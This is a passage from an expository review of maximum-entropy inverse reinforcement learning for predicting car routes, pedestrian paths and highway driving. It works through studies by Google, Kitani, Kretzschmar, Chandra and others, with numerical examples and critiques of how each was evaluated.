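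Both measures depend only on how closely the predictions match the routes people took, so they don't show whether the new routes are faster, safer or more pleasant. These people had an app suggesting routes to them, and Tran and colleagues point out that such data may not reflect the preferences of the wider population. If drivers mostly followed the app's suggestions, the scores would partly measure how well a model reproduces an earlier version of Google's routing.

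### How much the stochastic planning contributes

The Google researchers compared four ways of planning during fitting, each with four kinds of cost function. They always evaluated the single lowest-cost route under the learned costs, so the comparison isolates how much a probabilistic model helps in learning the costs. The table shows the percentage of car trips predicted exactly in the nine metropolitan areas. For comparison, the fastest route matched 40.3% of these trips, and the route with hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7%.

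| Planning method used in fitting | Weighted features | Neural network | One cost per segment | Network and segment costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best path | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Local rule | 45.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum-entropy model | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| Receding horizon | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

Replacing the single best path with the local rule, which evaluates each move by the best path after it, improves the score by 0.5 to 3.8 points. Then summing over all paths, as the full maximum-entropy model does, changes the score by between −0.7 and +0.2 points. In Pittsburgh, too, most of the improvement in predicting routes came before this last step. A model apparently has to allow for some variation in drivers' choices to learn good costs, but counting every remaining route hardly affects its best prediction.

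The receding-horizon method combines the two approaches by letting drivers choose randomly for a set number of moves before they follow the best path. In the earlier four-node network, at a cost of 1 per kilometre, a model with no random moves sends everyone along the direct 2 km road. With one random move, 26.5% of drivers head for node 2, because the model counts only the best path from there. With two random moves, the model also counts the detour through node 3, and the share rises to 33.1%, as in the full model.

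On the real road network, the best horizon was ten moves, and training was 70% faster than for the maximum-entropy model. Ten moves cover roughly a kilometre, or somewhat more because the researchers merged segments with no choice of turn. They suggest that people may consider all routes over a short distance and only approximate what lies beyond it.

The evidence for this is weak. With the best cost function, the receding-horizon method beat the next-best method by only 0.2 percentage points for both cars and two-wheelers. The p-values were 0.051 and 0.122, both above the usual 0.05 threshold, although the researchers note that their test is conservative. The method also had an extra setting to tune, and the paper doesn't describe a further set of trips for checking the chosen value. The gain in speed is much clearer than the gain in accuracy.

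The choice of cost function matters more. With receding-horizon planning, replacing weighted features with a neural network adds only 0.7 points, while giving each road segment its own cost adds 3.7, and doing both adds 4.8. The network had only two hidden layers of 18 units each, so a larger one might have done better. But any function of the recorded features must assign the same cost to two roads whose recorded features are identical, a limit that separate segment costs avoid.

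Some of these segment costs correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the database marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. The model learned from drivers' trips to cancel the penalty for private roads there. In Syracuse, it made a similar correction for a road that is closed from time to time, though a single fixed cost can't be right both when the road is open and when it is closed.

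Under receding-horizon planning, segment costs alone predict more car trips exactly than weighted features do, but their average log probability is much lower, at −26.7 compared with −3.9. The paper doesn't explain this, though a few trips with extremely low probabilities would be enough to cause it. Adding the neural network raises the average to −2.9, the best of the four.

Google's method uses the same link costs for every destination, unlike Zhao and Liang's. A navigation service can therefore calculate each cost once, store it and answer requests with a fast search for the lowest-cost path. If the costs depended on the destination, the service would have to recalculate them for every request.

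### Personal costs and a single predicted path

A more recent study predicts only the lowest-cost path but lets the costs vary from trip to trip. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, used 131,792 trips on a network of 14,769 links in Seoul. Their neural network estimates each link's cost from current traffic, departure time, land use around both ends of the trip, and how sharply the driver accelerated and turned on earlier days.

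Such a model is hard to train because a small change in costs usually leaves the lowest-cost path unchanged, and the gradient is then zero. During training, Kim and colleagues therefore use a distribution over paths, treating routes as if they followed the exponential formula, although the finished model outputs a single path. They estimate how often each link would be used by adding random amounts to the costs and searching again for the lowest-cost path.

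They tested the model on a random 20% of the trips. The table includes how they scored each model's output, because the method differs between models. *Coverage* is the share of the real route's length that the predicted route includes.

| Model | Overlap | Coverage | Edit distance | Route or routes scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal costs | 0.666 | 0.926 | 0.302 | Lowest-cost path |
| Path size logit | 0.527 | 0.631 | 0.385 | Average over 10 routes |
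| Path size logit, neural costs | 0.533 | 0.633 | 0.381 | Average over 10 routes |
| Recursive logit | 0.422 | 0.598 | 0.541 | Best of 30 simulated routes |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 0.445 | 0.573 | 0.576 | Best of 30 simulated routes |
| Perturbed utility | 0.489 | 0.901 | 0.476 | Most common of 30 simulated routes |

The scoring puts path size logit at a disadvantage because it averages overlap over the model's routes instead of using only the most probable one. Suppose the model gives the real route a probability of 60% and gives the remaining 40% to a route that has an overlap of 0.2. Its most probable route is correct, but its average overlap is only 0.68. This could explain part of the gap between 0.533 and 0.666.

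Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is generous to the recursive logit and the adversarial model, yet these two have the lowest overlap. A model that gave the real route a probability of 10% would include it among 30 simulated routes 96% of the time. Scores this low suggest that the fitted models spread their probability very thinly across many routes, which may reflect how the researchers set them up more than the methods themselves. The adversarial model also largely loses the lead it had in Shanghai, beating the recursive logit on overlap but doing worse on coverage and edit distance.

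Coverage doesn't penalise extra distance, so a prediction that includes the whole real route plus a long loop would score 1. The perturbed utility model comes close to the new model on coverage but scores far below it on overlap.

The new model also receives information about drivers and land use that the five reference models do not, and none of those five is a fastest-path model. Training penalises costs that differ too much from observed travel times, so without a fastest-path baseline it is unclear how much of the 0.666 comes from personal costs and how much from good traffic data.

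### Missing segments and drivers with few trips

These studies all start from complete routes, but real records often have gaps. According to Tran and colleagues, Mai and others showed in 2023 how to fit a recursive model to disconnected observations by adding up the probabilities of all possible routes across each gap.

In the four-node network, suppose a driver is recorded at nodes 1, 2 and 4, but the route from node 2 to node 4 is missing. They could have driven 2 km directly or 3 km through node 3. Filling the gap with the shorter route gives the trip a probability of 0.242, while allowing for both gives 0.331. Under the model, 27% of drivers at node 2 take the longer route, so always assuming the shorter one understates the distance people drive and makes the estimated cost of distance too high.

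The calculation depends on having the right model of both route choice and missing data. It can't correct for trips that are missing altogether or for a sample that leaves out certain kinds of driver.

Another problem is that some drivers and areas have very few recorded trips. Zhang and others (2024) applied *meta-learning* to drivers' preferred routes, which means training a model on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. The overlap between training and test data that Tran and colleagues warn about is a particular risk when testing such methods.

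### New cities and real changes to the road network

When the researchers applied each of Google's regional models to other regions, its accuracy fell. They interpret this as a sign that preferences differ locally, but road design and the quality of map data also vary between regions. The costs for individual road segments, which gave the largest improvement, can't transfer to other regions at all, and neither can those in the larger Pittsburgh model.

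In their August 2026 review, Tran and colleagues accept that Zhao and Liang's Shanghai model can predict trips to new destinations, but say this doesn't show that the learned costs would hold in another city or under a new transport policy. They class the Google results as emerging evidence, partly because the evaluation is proprietary. The Google researchers say that privacy requirements prevent them from releasing the data, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

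None of these road studies fits a model before a closure or toll and then checks its predictions against what drivers did afterwards. Tran and colleagues say that, for such predictions, the analyst should remove a closed road from the set of allowed moves, because a large penalty would still leave some probability of driving down it. They add that the analyst should then recalculate traffic and route choices in turn until they agree, since diverted drivers will slow down the roads they move to.

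## Pedestrian paths indoors, on streets and in crowds

Unlike a driver, who chooses between a few roads at each junction, a person crossing a lobby can take any path around the furniture, and the other people there keep moving. In 2009, Ziebart and colleagues applied the maximum-entropy model to pedestrians so that a robot could predict where people would go and stay out of their way. They assumed that people walk efficiently towards a destination. The robot then balanced its travel time against the disruption it would cause.

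Suppose the robot's direct route takes 10 seconds and has a 40% chance of blocking someone, while a detour takes 13 seconds and has a 5% chance. If the designers count blocking someone as a 10-second delay, the expected totals are 14 seconds for the direct route and 13.5 for the detour, so the robot should take the detour. If they count it as a 5-second delay, the totals are 12 and 13.25 seconds, and the robot should go straight. Calculating the chances of blocking someone requires a probability distribution over pedestrians' paths, which a predictor that outputs a single path doesn't provide.

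A grid of positions leaves out momentum, which Ratliff and colleagues consider necessary to describe a walker accurately. If the state is only the square someone stands on, people walking north and south across it have the same next-step probabilities when they share a destination. Adding movement to the state requires more computation. A room 10 metres square has 2,500 squares of 20 cm, but 60,000 states if each one also records one of eight headings and three speeds. Ratliff and colleagues instead combine a simple long-term plan with a more detailed model of local behaviour, the approach that improved their predictions of taxi turns.

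### Learning costs from filmed scenes

In *Activity Forecasting* (2012), Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues learned walking costs from 92 surveillance videos of two outdoor scenes, in which people walked up to a car, walked away from one, or passed through. A program labelled each part of the image as grass, pavement, sidewalk, kerb, gravel, fence, building, car or person. The researchers projected these labels onto the ground and divided it into cells.

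Each label produced four features, one for the program's confidence in the label and three for the distance to the labelled object. A constant feature represented travel time, and three more came from a program that tracked the pedestrian, for a total of 40. The cost of a cell is a weighted sum of these features, as in the taxi model.

Kitani and colleagues trained their model on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. In the forecasting test, they fixed the start and the destination and scored each step of the real path.

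| Predictor | Average log probability per step | Equivalent probability of each real step |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy model | −1.594 | 20% |
| Next-step model | −1.935 | 14% |
| Markov model | −2.152 | 12% |
| Random walk | −2.197 | 11% |

The random walk assigns equal probability to nine moves, which determines its score. The Markov model scores only slightly better because so few people had crossed any given cell. The next-step model uses the features of the neighbouring cells but doesn't account for later steps.

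The maximum-entropy model leads by a wide margin, but it is the only one of the four that uses the destination. Much of its lead could come from that information rather than from the learned preference for sidewalks over car parks. Comparing it with a planner that is given the same destination but minimizes only travel time would separate the two explanations. Kitani and colleagues show a forecast from such a planner in a figure, where the predicted path ignores the sidewalk, but they don't report a score for it.

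They also tested whether the costs transfer from one scene to the other. They measured error with the *modified Hausdorff distance*, which matches each point on one path to a nearby point on the other within 15 time steps, so a prediction isn't penalized for being slightly early or late. They averaged the distance over 5,000 paths drawn from the model, so a model that spreads its probability widely scores badly even if its most likely path is accurate.

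| Scene used for testing | Costs learned in the same scene | Costs learned in the other scene |
|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 9.85 pixels | 10.44 pixels |
| Scene B | 8.98 pixels | 7.49 pixels |

Costs learned in scene B raise the error in scene A by 6%. Costs learned in scene A do better in scene B than scene B's own costs do, which Kitani and colleagues attribute to scene A's larger number of training videos. This is more direct evidence of transfer than the road studies offer, but it comes from only two scenes with the same kinds of activity and surface. A comparison with the travel-time planner is again missing, and it matters because a preference for short paths would transfer almost anywhere.

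### When the tracker is wrong

A video tracker can lose a pedestrian behind a tree or start following someone else. Kitani and colleagues therefore treat the person's true position as hidden and the tracker's output as noisy evidence about it. They add the log-probability of this output to the path formula as a feature with its own weight. If the tracker is unreliable, training can lower this weight, and the model then relies more on the learned costs of the scene.

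They tried this on two trackers, again with the start and destination known. One reported only confident detections and left long gaps, while the other reported a position in every frame but tended to drift. Correction reduced the average distance from the true path from 52.1 to 1.4 pixels for the tracker with gaps, and from 19.9 to 5.3 pixels for the one that drifted. The tracker with gaps ended up more accurate, presumably because a planner can fill a gap with a sensible path, whereas a drifting tracker gives it evidence for the wrong path.

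This is the pedestrian version of the missing-road-segment problem, and it carries a similar risk because the corrected tracks already contain the model's assumptions about how people walk. An analyst who used them to study whether people take low-cost paths would partly be measuring the effect of the correction.

### Guessing where a walker is going

A robot or a car usually has to infer where a pedestrian is going. The calculation is the same as for taxis, and it is difficult because a pedestrian might be heading for almost any cell, which leaves many candidate destinations.

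Solving the problem separately for each candidate destination would take thousands of backward passes. Kitani and colleagues avoid this by swapping the roles of start and destination. When every move has a certain outcome, a path's total cost is the same added up in either direction, so one pass outwards from the start gives the partition function to every cell. A second calculation includes the tracker's observations so far, and the ratio between the two results measures progress towards each cell.

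In the pedestrian test, the candidate destinations were the edges of the scene for people who were leaving or passing through, and the outlines of detected cars for people approaching one. For most activities, the forecast's error was close to its minimum after about 30% of the track, whereas the taxi model's destination error was still falling after 80% of the trip. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the pedestrian test measures the distance between paths, and its candidate destinations were far more restricted than the streets of Pittsburgh.

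Rehder, Wirth and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to infer the destinations as well. From the observations so far, it produces a distribution over possible end points, which a planning stage then uses as goals. They trained the inference and planning together as a single network through inverse reinforcement learning. Inferring the destinations removes the need to list doors or cars in advance, but an error in the predicted paths can then come from a wrong destination or from a wrong estimate of where people prefer to walk.

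### From one walker to several

All of these models predict one person at a time, though their cost functions can account for other people. Henry (2010) learned from example traces how people trade off reaching their goal quickly against moving with the flow, avoiding dense areas and keeping to one side. Some of these factors change over time, and a walker can observe them only partly. But a cost for crowded areas treats the crowd as part of the surroundings, so it doesn't capture how two people who meet in a corridor react to each other.

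Suppose two pedestrians walking toward each other in a corridor each step to their own right with probability 70% and to their own left with probability 30%. They pass if both step right or both step left, but end up on the same side if one steps right and the other left. Predicting their steps independently would put them on the same side 42% of the time.

A joint model assigns a penalty to each combination of the two walkers' steps. Suppose the penalty is 0 if both step right, 0.85 if both step left, and 6 for each of the two mismatches, because they bring the walkers too close. At a noise scale of 1, the probabilities are 69.8% for both right, 29.8% for both left, and 0.3% for the mismatches together. Each person still steps right 70% of the time, but they almost never collide.

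*Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation* (Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2012) used maximum entropy to learn a probability distribution over entire trajectories. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues) developed the approach further. Its model assigns a probability to each *composite trajectory*, which contains everyone's movements in one encounter. The model represents each person's path as a smooth curve instead of a series of grid squares, so the cost function can include speed and acceleration.

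The cost adds up five features over time and over all the people: travel time, squared acceleration, squared speed, closeness to other people, and closeness to the nearest obstacle. Each closeness feature is one divided by the squared distance, so halving the distance between two walkers quadruples that part of the cost.

Composite trajectories fall into *homotopy classes* according to the side on which people pass each other and obstacles. A path to the left of a pillar and one to the right belong to different classes because neither can be bent gradually into the other without going through the pillar. Kretzschmar and colleagues first assign a probability to each class and then, within the class, a distribution over the exact curves. The probability of a class depends on whether people pass on the left or right, whether anyone walks through the middle of a group, and the cost of the lowest-cost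 composite trajectory in that class.

This last choice changes how the model treats alternatives. If a pillar stands to one side of a corridor, the best paths on either side might have equal costs while three times as many comparable paths fit through the wider gap. A plain maximum-entropy model sums over all these paths and predicts that 75% of people will take the wider gap. A model that compares only the best path in each class predicts an even split. *LESS is More* (2020) criticizes the way Boltzmann predictions depend on the available alternatives, which also inflated traffic on the hill road with extra slip roads. Kretzschmar and colleagues' two-stage model avoids this problem when choosing between sides, though they don't present it as a remedy. Within each class, the model still spreads probability over all the curves.

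### How the joint model computes its averages

Fitting the weights again requires the expected feature totals, but these can't be computed from a table of soft values when the trajectories are smooth curves that depend on each other. Kretzschmar and colleagues estimate the totals by sampling trajectories from the model. A sampler makes small random changes to the curves and tends to accept those that lower the cost. It rarely moves from one class to another, because it would have to pass through trajectories on which people nearly collide. The researchers therefore start a separate sampler in each class, at the lowest-cost trajectory that a search finds there.

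The number of classes grows exponentially with the number of pairs of people, because each pair can pass on the left or the right. Four people form six pairs, which gives up to 64 combinations. Ten people form 45 pairs, which gives up to about 35 trillion. The program therefore keeps only a few candidates. It draws a map of the free space in which each line runs midway between obstacles, finds the shortest few routes for each person on that map, and combines them. Combinations with long detours would have had very low probability anyway.

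The earlier method could reduce computation by treating the best trajectory in each class as the only one. Real pedestrians deviate from the best trajectory, so according to Kretzschmar and colleagues, this approximation underestimated the feature totals and gave too much probability to implausible classes.

### Tests against social forces

Kretzschmar and colleagues used motion capture to record four people for an hour in an 11 by 8 metre area. They gave the participants newspaper articles to read and memorise at numbered places, to take their minds off walking. At a signal, everyone walked to their next place at once, so their paths kept crossing. The recording produced 81 composite trajectories. A second dataset, from earlier work by Pellegrini and colleagues, has 71 composite trajectories of three to five people each, filmed over 12 minutes outside a hotel.

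The researchers compared their model with the 2012 version and with two methods that each give a single prediction. The *social force* model, which Helbing and Molnar proposed in 1995, moves each person as if the destination pulled them and obstacles and other people pushed them away. In *reciprocal velocity obstacles*, a method from robotics, every agent chooses a velocity that avoids collisions, assuming the others will do the same. The researchers fitted both to the same training data and features.

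In five-fold cross-validation, the new model had the lowest prediction error on both datasets for forecasts up to four seconds ahead. The errors in metres appear only in graphs. The paper also compares how closely each method reproduces the average features of real walks, but Kretzschmar and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours their own method, which is fitted to match those averages.

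Every method received each person's last recorded position as their destination. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.3 metres per second, someone covers about 5 metres in four seconds, a large part of the way across the recording area, so knowing the end point makes the path much easier to predict. The comparison is still fair because all the methods had the same information, but the errors would probably be larger if the destinations were unknown. Inferring destinations is also harder with several people. Kretzschmar and colleagues' formula applies Bayes' rule to everyone's destinations together, and four people with five possible exits each have 625 combinations.

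Ten people also watched animated trajectories and judged whether each came from humans or from an algorithm. They judged 79% of the real recordings to be human, compared with 68% of the new model's trajectories, 40% of the 2012 version's and 35% of those from social forces. The new model's movements evidently look natural, but a natural-looking forecast can still be wrong, for example by sending two people past each other on the left when they in fact passed on the right.

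### People near a robot

A robot that uses the joint model treats itself as one of the walkers. It computes the most probable composite trajectory, follows its own part of it, and recalculates five times a second. In one trial, a robotic wheelchair predicted that an approaching pedestrian would pass an obstacle on one side. The pedestrian insisted on the other side, so the wheelchair changed its plan and gave way.

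Kretzschmar and colleagues compared this planner in simulation with one that assumes people keep a constant velocity. They had recorded two pedestrians stepping aside for a third in a hallway, and each planner took the third person's place in ten such scenarios. The joint model kept an average minimum distance of 0.34 metres, moved at 0.56 metres per second and was never blocked. The constant-velocity planner came within 0.16 metres when its planned margin was small. With a margin of 0.8 metres it kept a similar distance to the joint model, but its speed fell to 0.27 metres per second and its path was blocked 60% of the time.

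Using recorded pedestrians biases the simulation towards the joint model. The two pedestrians step aside at the same moment whatever the planner does, because they were reacting to the person it replaced, so a planner built to rely on cooperation is bound to do well. The simulation can't show whether they would have made the same room for a machine. The wheelchair trials were single encounters with known destinations and did not measure prediction error.

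The assumption matters because the costs describe how people behave around other people. Someone might give a wheelchair more room than they would give a colleague, or stop to see what it does. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues studied the question with a real robot and used the results of 488 runs to argue for modelling cooperation. Kretzschmar and colleagues expect their model to fail in evacuations, where each person looks after their own interests.

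### Short forecasts and long ones

The simplest forecast is that a pedestrian will keep walking in the same direction at the same speed. It needs no training data, map or destination. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) uses this baseline to examine what neural networks gain from additional information. Removing the more distant past from a network's input didn't make its predictions worse, but adding the past movements of nearby pedestrians did. The paper concludes that interactions between pedestrians usually have little influence on their paths and are too complex for the networks to predict.

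This also challenges the joint models, though less directly. If people hardly affect each other in most recorded scenes, modelling their interactions will do little to reduce the average error over those scenes. By contrast, participants in the motion-capture experiment had to cross paths repeatedly. A fair test would report errors separately for encounters and for people walking alone.

The baseline's weakness is clearest at a corner. If someone walking at 1.3 metres per second turns left after two seconds, the constant-velocity forecast is exact until the turn but wrong by 3.7 metres two seconds later. A planner given a destination round the corner will predict the turn, because the wall blocks every other route. Without the destination, it can still divide its probability between turning and going straight on. In an open square with nobody in the way, the planner and the baseline would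 make nearly the same forecast, and the planner's might be less accurate because of its grid.

The length of the forecast determines which information is useful. Over a second or two, a person's current velocity provides most of the information needed. *Goal Driven Long Term Trajectory Prediction* points out that small errors accumulate over longer periods, and that to stay consistent to the end, a forecast must account for where the person means to go. The paper's neural network has one channel for the goal and another for the movement.

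Kretzschmar and colleagues' robot similarly uses the joint model only for roughly the next ten seconds. Beyond that, it plans each person's path independently, based only on travel time and distance to obstacles. The joint model is limited in this way because longer forecasts take more computing time and predictions of how people will cooperate become less certain. Google's receding-horizon method for roads involves the same kind of compromise.

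Deo and Trivedi (2020) use the maximum-entropy model only for the coarse part of the forecast. The model computes soft values over a grid of the scene and infers plausible goals and the paths to them together. A neural network then turns each sampled sequence of grid cells into a smooth trajectory. The planner therefore determines which way someone goes around an obstacle, and the network adds the momentum that a grid leaves out. The method is no longer among the most accurate. One public leaderboard ranks it 51st on the Stanford drone footage, with an average displacement error of 12.58 (researchers usually score this dataset in pixels).

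### Crowds and recent benchmarks

Later work has changed both the features and the amount of data. In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, Fahad, Chen and Guo replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and trained it on tracks from a business centre in Osaka, where sensors above head height had followed about 3.25 million pedestrians over 92 days. They chose an area with few obstacles so that the network would learn mainly from how people respond to each other.

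For each step, the network receives the distance to the goal, the number of people nearby, and a map of the surroundings out to 5 metres. The map is divided into ten zones and records whether anyone is in each zone, along with their approximate speed and direction. Fahad and colleagues report acceptable accuracy compared with other methods. Their simulated walkers also follow a leader, or split up around someone and rejoin, although the model has no explicit rule for this. Unlike models of composite trajectories, this model assigns a reward to one walker's moves and treats the neighbours as part of the situation.

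Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, changed the feature that represents other people so that it anticipates collisions. The inverse-square feature depends only on distance, so it penalises two friends walking side by side a metre apart 16 times as much per second as two strangers heading straight for each other from 4 metres away, although the strangers would collide in about a second and a half. A feature based on the coming collision can penalise the strangers without penalising the friends.

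*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2025) lets each person in a scene have different cost weights. One walker may care more about keeping their distance and another about arriving quickly. A multiplayer game solver then computes how they would move together. The equations become unstable when people walk in nearly straight lines, because the costs are then almost flat. The researchers adjust the spread of the predicted moves to make the equations solvable, at some loss of accuracy.

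They tested the method on ETH and UCY, a standard collection of five pedestrian scenes, and on Speedway, their own recordings from a busy university junction. The table gives displacement errors in metres for their method, a maximum-entropy model with one set of costs for everybody, and three of the best neural predictors. The ETH and UCY columns are unweighted averages of the paper's results for the five scenes.

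| Predictor | ETH and UCY, average error | ETH and UCY, final error | Speedway, average error | Speedway, final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of costs | 0.52 | 1.17 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Costs for each person | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| AgentFormer | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Expert-Goals | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The multi-agent method performs about as well as the neural predictors on the five standard scenes and better than them on Speedway. According to the paper's abstract, it improves on the single-agent model more than twofold on Speedway, but the results show reductions of 35% in average error and 25% in final error. The twofold improvement appears on ETH and UCY, where the errors fall by 58% and 70%. These results fit poorly with Chandra and colleagues' explanation that one set of costs works reasonably well in sparse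 crowds but fails in dense ones, because they describe ETH and UCY as the sparse datasets.

The comparison changes both the individual weights and the interactions, so some of the gain may come from the weights rather than the interactions. The paper also doesn't explain how to choose weights for someone who hasn't been observed before, which a robot would need to do for nearly everyone it meets.

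The results for the neural predictors depend on scoring details that the paper leaves out. Several of these methods produce multiple possible paths, and scoring only the one closest to the real path lowers the error, as it did for the simulated routes in the Seoul study. The cost-based method includes a feature for the distance to the goal. If the test used people's actual endpoints as goals, this method used information that was unavailable to predictors working only from past positions.

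Speedway has only 20 recorded tracks, five in each of four directions. Its 500 scenes are every possible combination of three tracks from different directions. The walkers in most scenes probably never met, so their paths can't show how they would have reacted to each other. Each track also appears in many scenes, so if the 60–40 split between training and testing was by scene, nearly every track in the test data was in the training data too.

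On JRDB, another pedestrian benchmark, the multi-agent method had an error of 2.64 and the single-agent model had an error of 4.25. Two methods that also use the pedestrians' body poses did slightly better than the multi-agent method, at 2.51 and 2.56. None of these comparisons includes a constant-velocity forecast, even though Chandra and colleagues build constant velocity into their model of movement and note that people typically walk in straight lines at nearly the same speed.

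## Driving recorded as continuous trajectories

A driver coming up behind a slow lorry has a few seconds to decide whether to follow it or change lanes. Cameras and driving simulators record positions and speeds many times a second, so the path is a smooth curve instead of a list of road segments.

The tables of soft values that work for road networks become too large for continuous driving data. With 100 possible values for each of a car's two coordinates, its heading and its speed, there are 100 million states. Including a second car multiplies this by 100 million. The probability formula still applies, but analysts can only approximate the partition function. One method considers only trajectories very close to the recorded one. Another replaces all possible trajectories with a short list of candidates.

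### Expanding the cost around a recording

Levine and Koltun calculate how the total cost of the recorded trajectory changes with small changes to the controls. They need the gradient g, which is the slope of the cost for each control input, and the matrix H, which describes its curvature. They then treat the cost everywhere else as a quadratic function with this slope and curvature. The exponential of minus such a function is a bell curve, and its integral has an exact formula. The log probability density of the recording is then approximately

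−½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of control inputs.

Suppose a driver chooses only a speed, and the cost is a weight w times the squared difference from a preferred speed of 30 metres per second. At a recorded speed of 31, the slope and curvature of the cost are both 2w, so the formula gives a log density of −w + ½ log(2w) − 0.92. Raising the weight lowers the first term, because the driver wasn't going at exactly the preferred speed, and raises the second, because a steeper cost concentrates the probability near that speed. The best fit is a weight of 0.5, where the log density is −1.42, compared with −1.82 at 0.1 and −2.23 at 2.

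The approximation is exact in this example because the cost is quadratic. It can be badly wrong when the driver has a second good option. Suppose overtaking the lorry would have cost 3 units less than staying behind it, and the cost function has the same shape around each option. The full model would give staying behind a probability of only about 5%, so a recording of a driver who stayed behind would be evidence that the weights are wrong. The local formula gives the same value whether or not overtaking is possible, because it depends only on costs near the recorded trajectory.

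Levine and Koltun consider this an advantage for some data. A skilled driver may take every bend perfectly on a poorly chosen route, and the method can learn from the bends without assuming that the route was good. They acknowledge that the method wastes information when the whole trajectory was well chosen. The features must also vary smoothly, which rules out a fixed penalty for a collision, and the recording must lie near a low point of the cost, or the logarithm in the formula may be undefined. To avoid this problem during fitting, they add artificial curvature and gradually remove it.

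They tested the method on people driving a simulated car in aggressive, evasive and tailgating styles. Each demonstration lasted 13 seconds. They compared trajectories generated from the learned costs with held-out demonstrations that began in the same positions. In the aggressive style, the model's average speed was within 0.1 km/h of the human driver's, and it spent the same 3.5 seconds close behind other cars. It spent 12.5 seconds close in front of them, compared with 16.7 for the human driver. The tailgating model was less accurate, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with the human driver's 115.3. These statistics suggest that the model captured the broad styles, but two cars with the same average speed can be in different lanes throughout. They don't say whether the simulated traffic reacted to the driver.

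### Replacing all trajectories with a list

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a driver picks from a limited number of plans. For each five-second scene, their program generates plans that end in the current lane or an adjacent one, at each of 11 speeds from 5 metres per second below the current speed to 5 above. A car with a lane on each side therefore has 33 candidates. The program joins the starting position to each end state with a smooth curve.

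The partition function is now a sum over this list, and fitting works as it does for road networks.

The results depend on what the list contains. Suppose a driver behind a lorry stays in lane in seven of ten similar scenes and changes lanes in the other three, and the only penalty is a fixed amount for changing lanes.

| Candidates that stay in lane | Candidates that change lanes | Predicted lane changes at a cost of 0.85 | Cost fitted to the ten scenes |
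|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 3 | 56% | 1.95 |
| 5 | 1 | 8% | −0.76 |

Although the driver behaves the same way in every row, generating three versions of the lane change more than doubles its fitted penalty, and generating five versions of staying in lane makes changing lanes look attractive in itself. Extra slip roads distorted the predictions for the hill road in the same way, but here the analyst's own program creates the duplicates. On Huang and colleagues' list, two thirds of the candidate trajectories for a car in a middle lane are lane changes. Half the cars in their test never changed lanes while on camera, so the fitted weights must partly compensate for the list's high share of lane changes, most likely through the weight on sideways acceleration.

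Wu, Sun and colleagues try to correct for this in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020). Their program generates collision-free paths, smooths them so a car could follow them, and gives each several speed profiles. If two cars approach the same spot, it generates separate profiles for going first and for giving way. It then divides the range of feature values into bins and resamples the candidates so that each bin holds roughly the same number. In the lorry example, this would bring the fitted cost back to 0.85 in every row. The analyst still has to choose the features and the bins, which amounts to choosing a reference distribution.

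On test trajectories of cars driving freely, resampling improved the log likelihood from −259 to −239 and reduced the position error of the best prediction from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. For cars merging with traffic, it improved the log likelihood from −557 to −516, but the position error rose slightly, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres.

### Personal and pooled costs on a highway

Huang and colleagues tested their model on video recordings of the morning rush hour along 640 metres of US Highway 101. They chose 100 cars, half of which changed lanes. The features include speed, acceleration, *jerk* (how quickly acceleration changes), time gaps to the cars in front and behind, and how much the driver's movements force others to brake.

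They fitted separate weights for each driver, and a pooled set using 150 trajectories from 20 vehicles. One baseline combined two standard sets of driving rules, the intelligent driver model for following other cars and MOBIL for changing lanes. The other assumed constant velocity.

| Predictor | Average error after five seconds |
|---|---|
| Personal costs | 2.07 m |
| Pooled costs | 2.68 m |
| Driving rules | 4.50 m |
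| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The scoring exaggerates the cost models' lead over the baselines. Huang and colleagues took the three most probable candidate trajectories from the cost models and kept the one that ended closest to the car's real position, but they gave each baseline only one guess. Candidates in the same lane whose final speeds differ by 1 metre per second end about 2.5 metres apart. If the top three are neighbours, and the car is equally likely to end up anywhere within 3.75 metres of the middle one, the middle candidate alone would be wrong by 1.9 metres on average, and the best of the three by 0.6.

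The personal and pooled models are both allowed three guesses, so the difference between them may instead come from how the researchers split the data. Each car was on camera for 50 to 70 seconds, and the researchers cut this recording into 50 five-second clips, 35 for fitting and 15 for testing. The clips must start about a second apart, so neighbouring clips share roughly four of their five seconds, and almost every test clip overlaps with some used for fitting. The personal model's lead of 0.61 metres may therefore come partly from being tested on the same stretch of driving it was fitted to. To show that drivers have stable preferences, the researchers would need to test each model on a different trip by the same driver.

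The system also has no personal weights for a driver it has never observed. *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposes learning a probability distribution over cost functions instead of a single pooled one. The driving styles extracted this way matched those that participants in a user study perceived.

### Replaying traffic or letting it react

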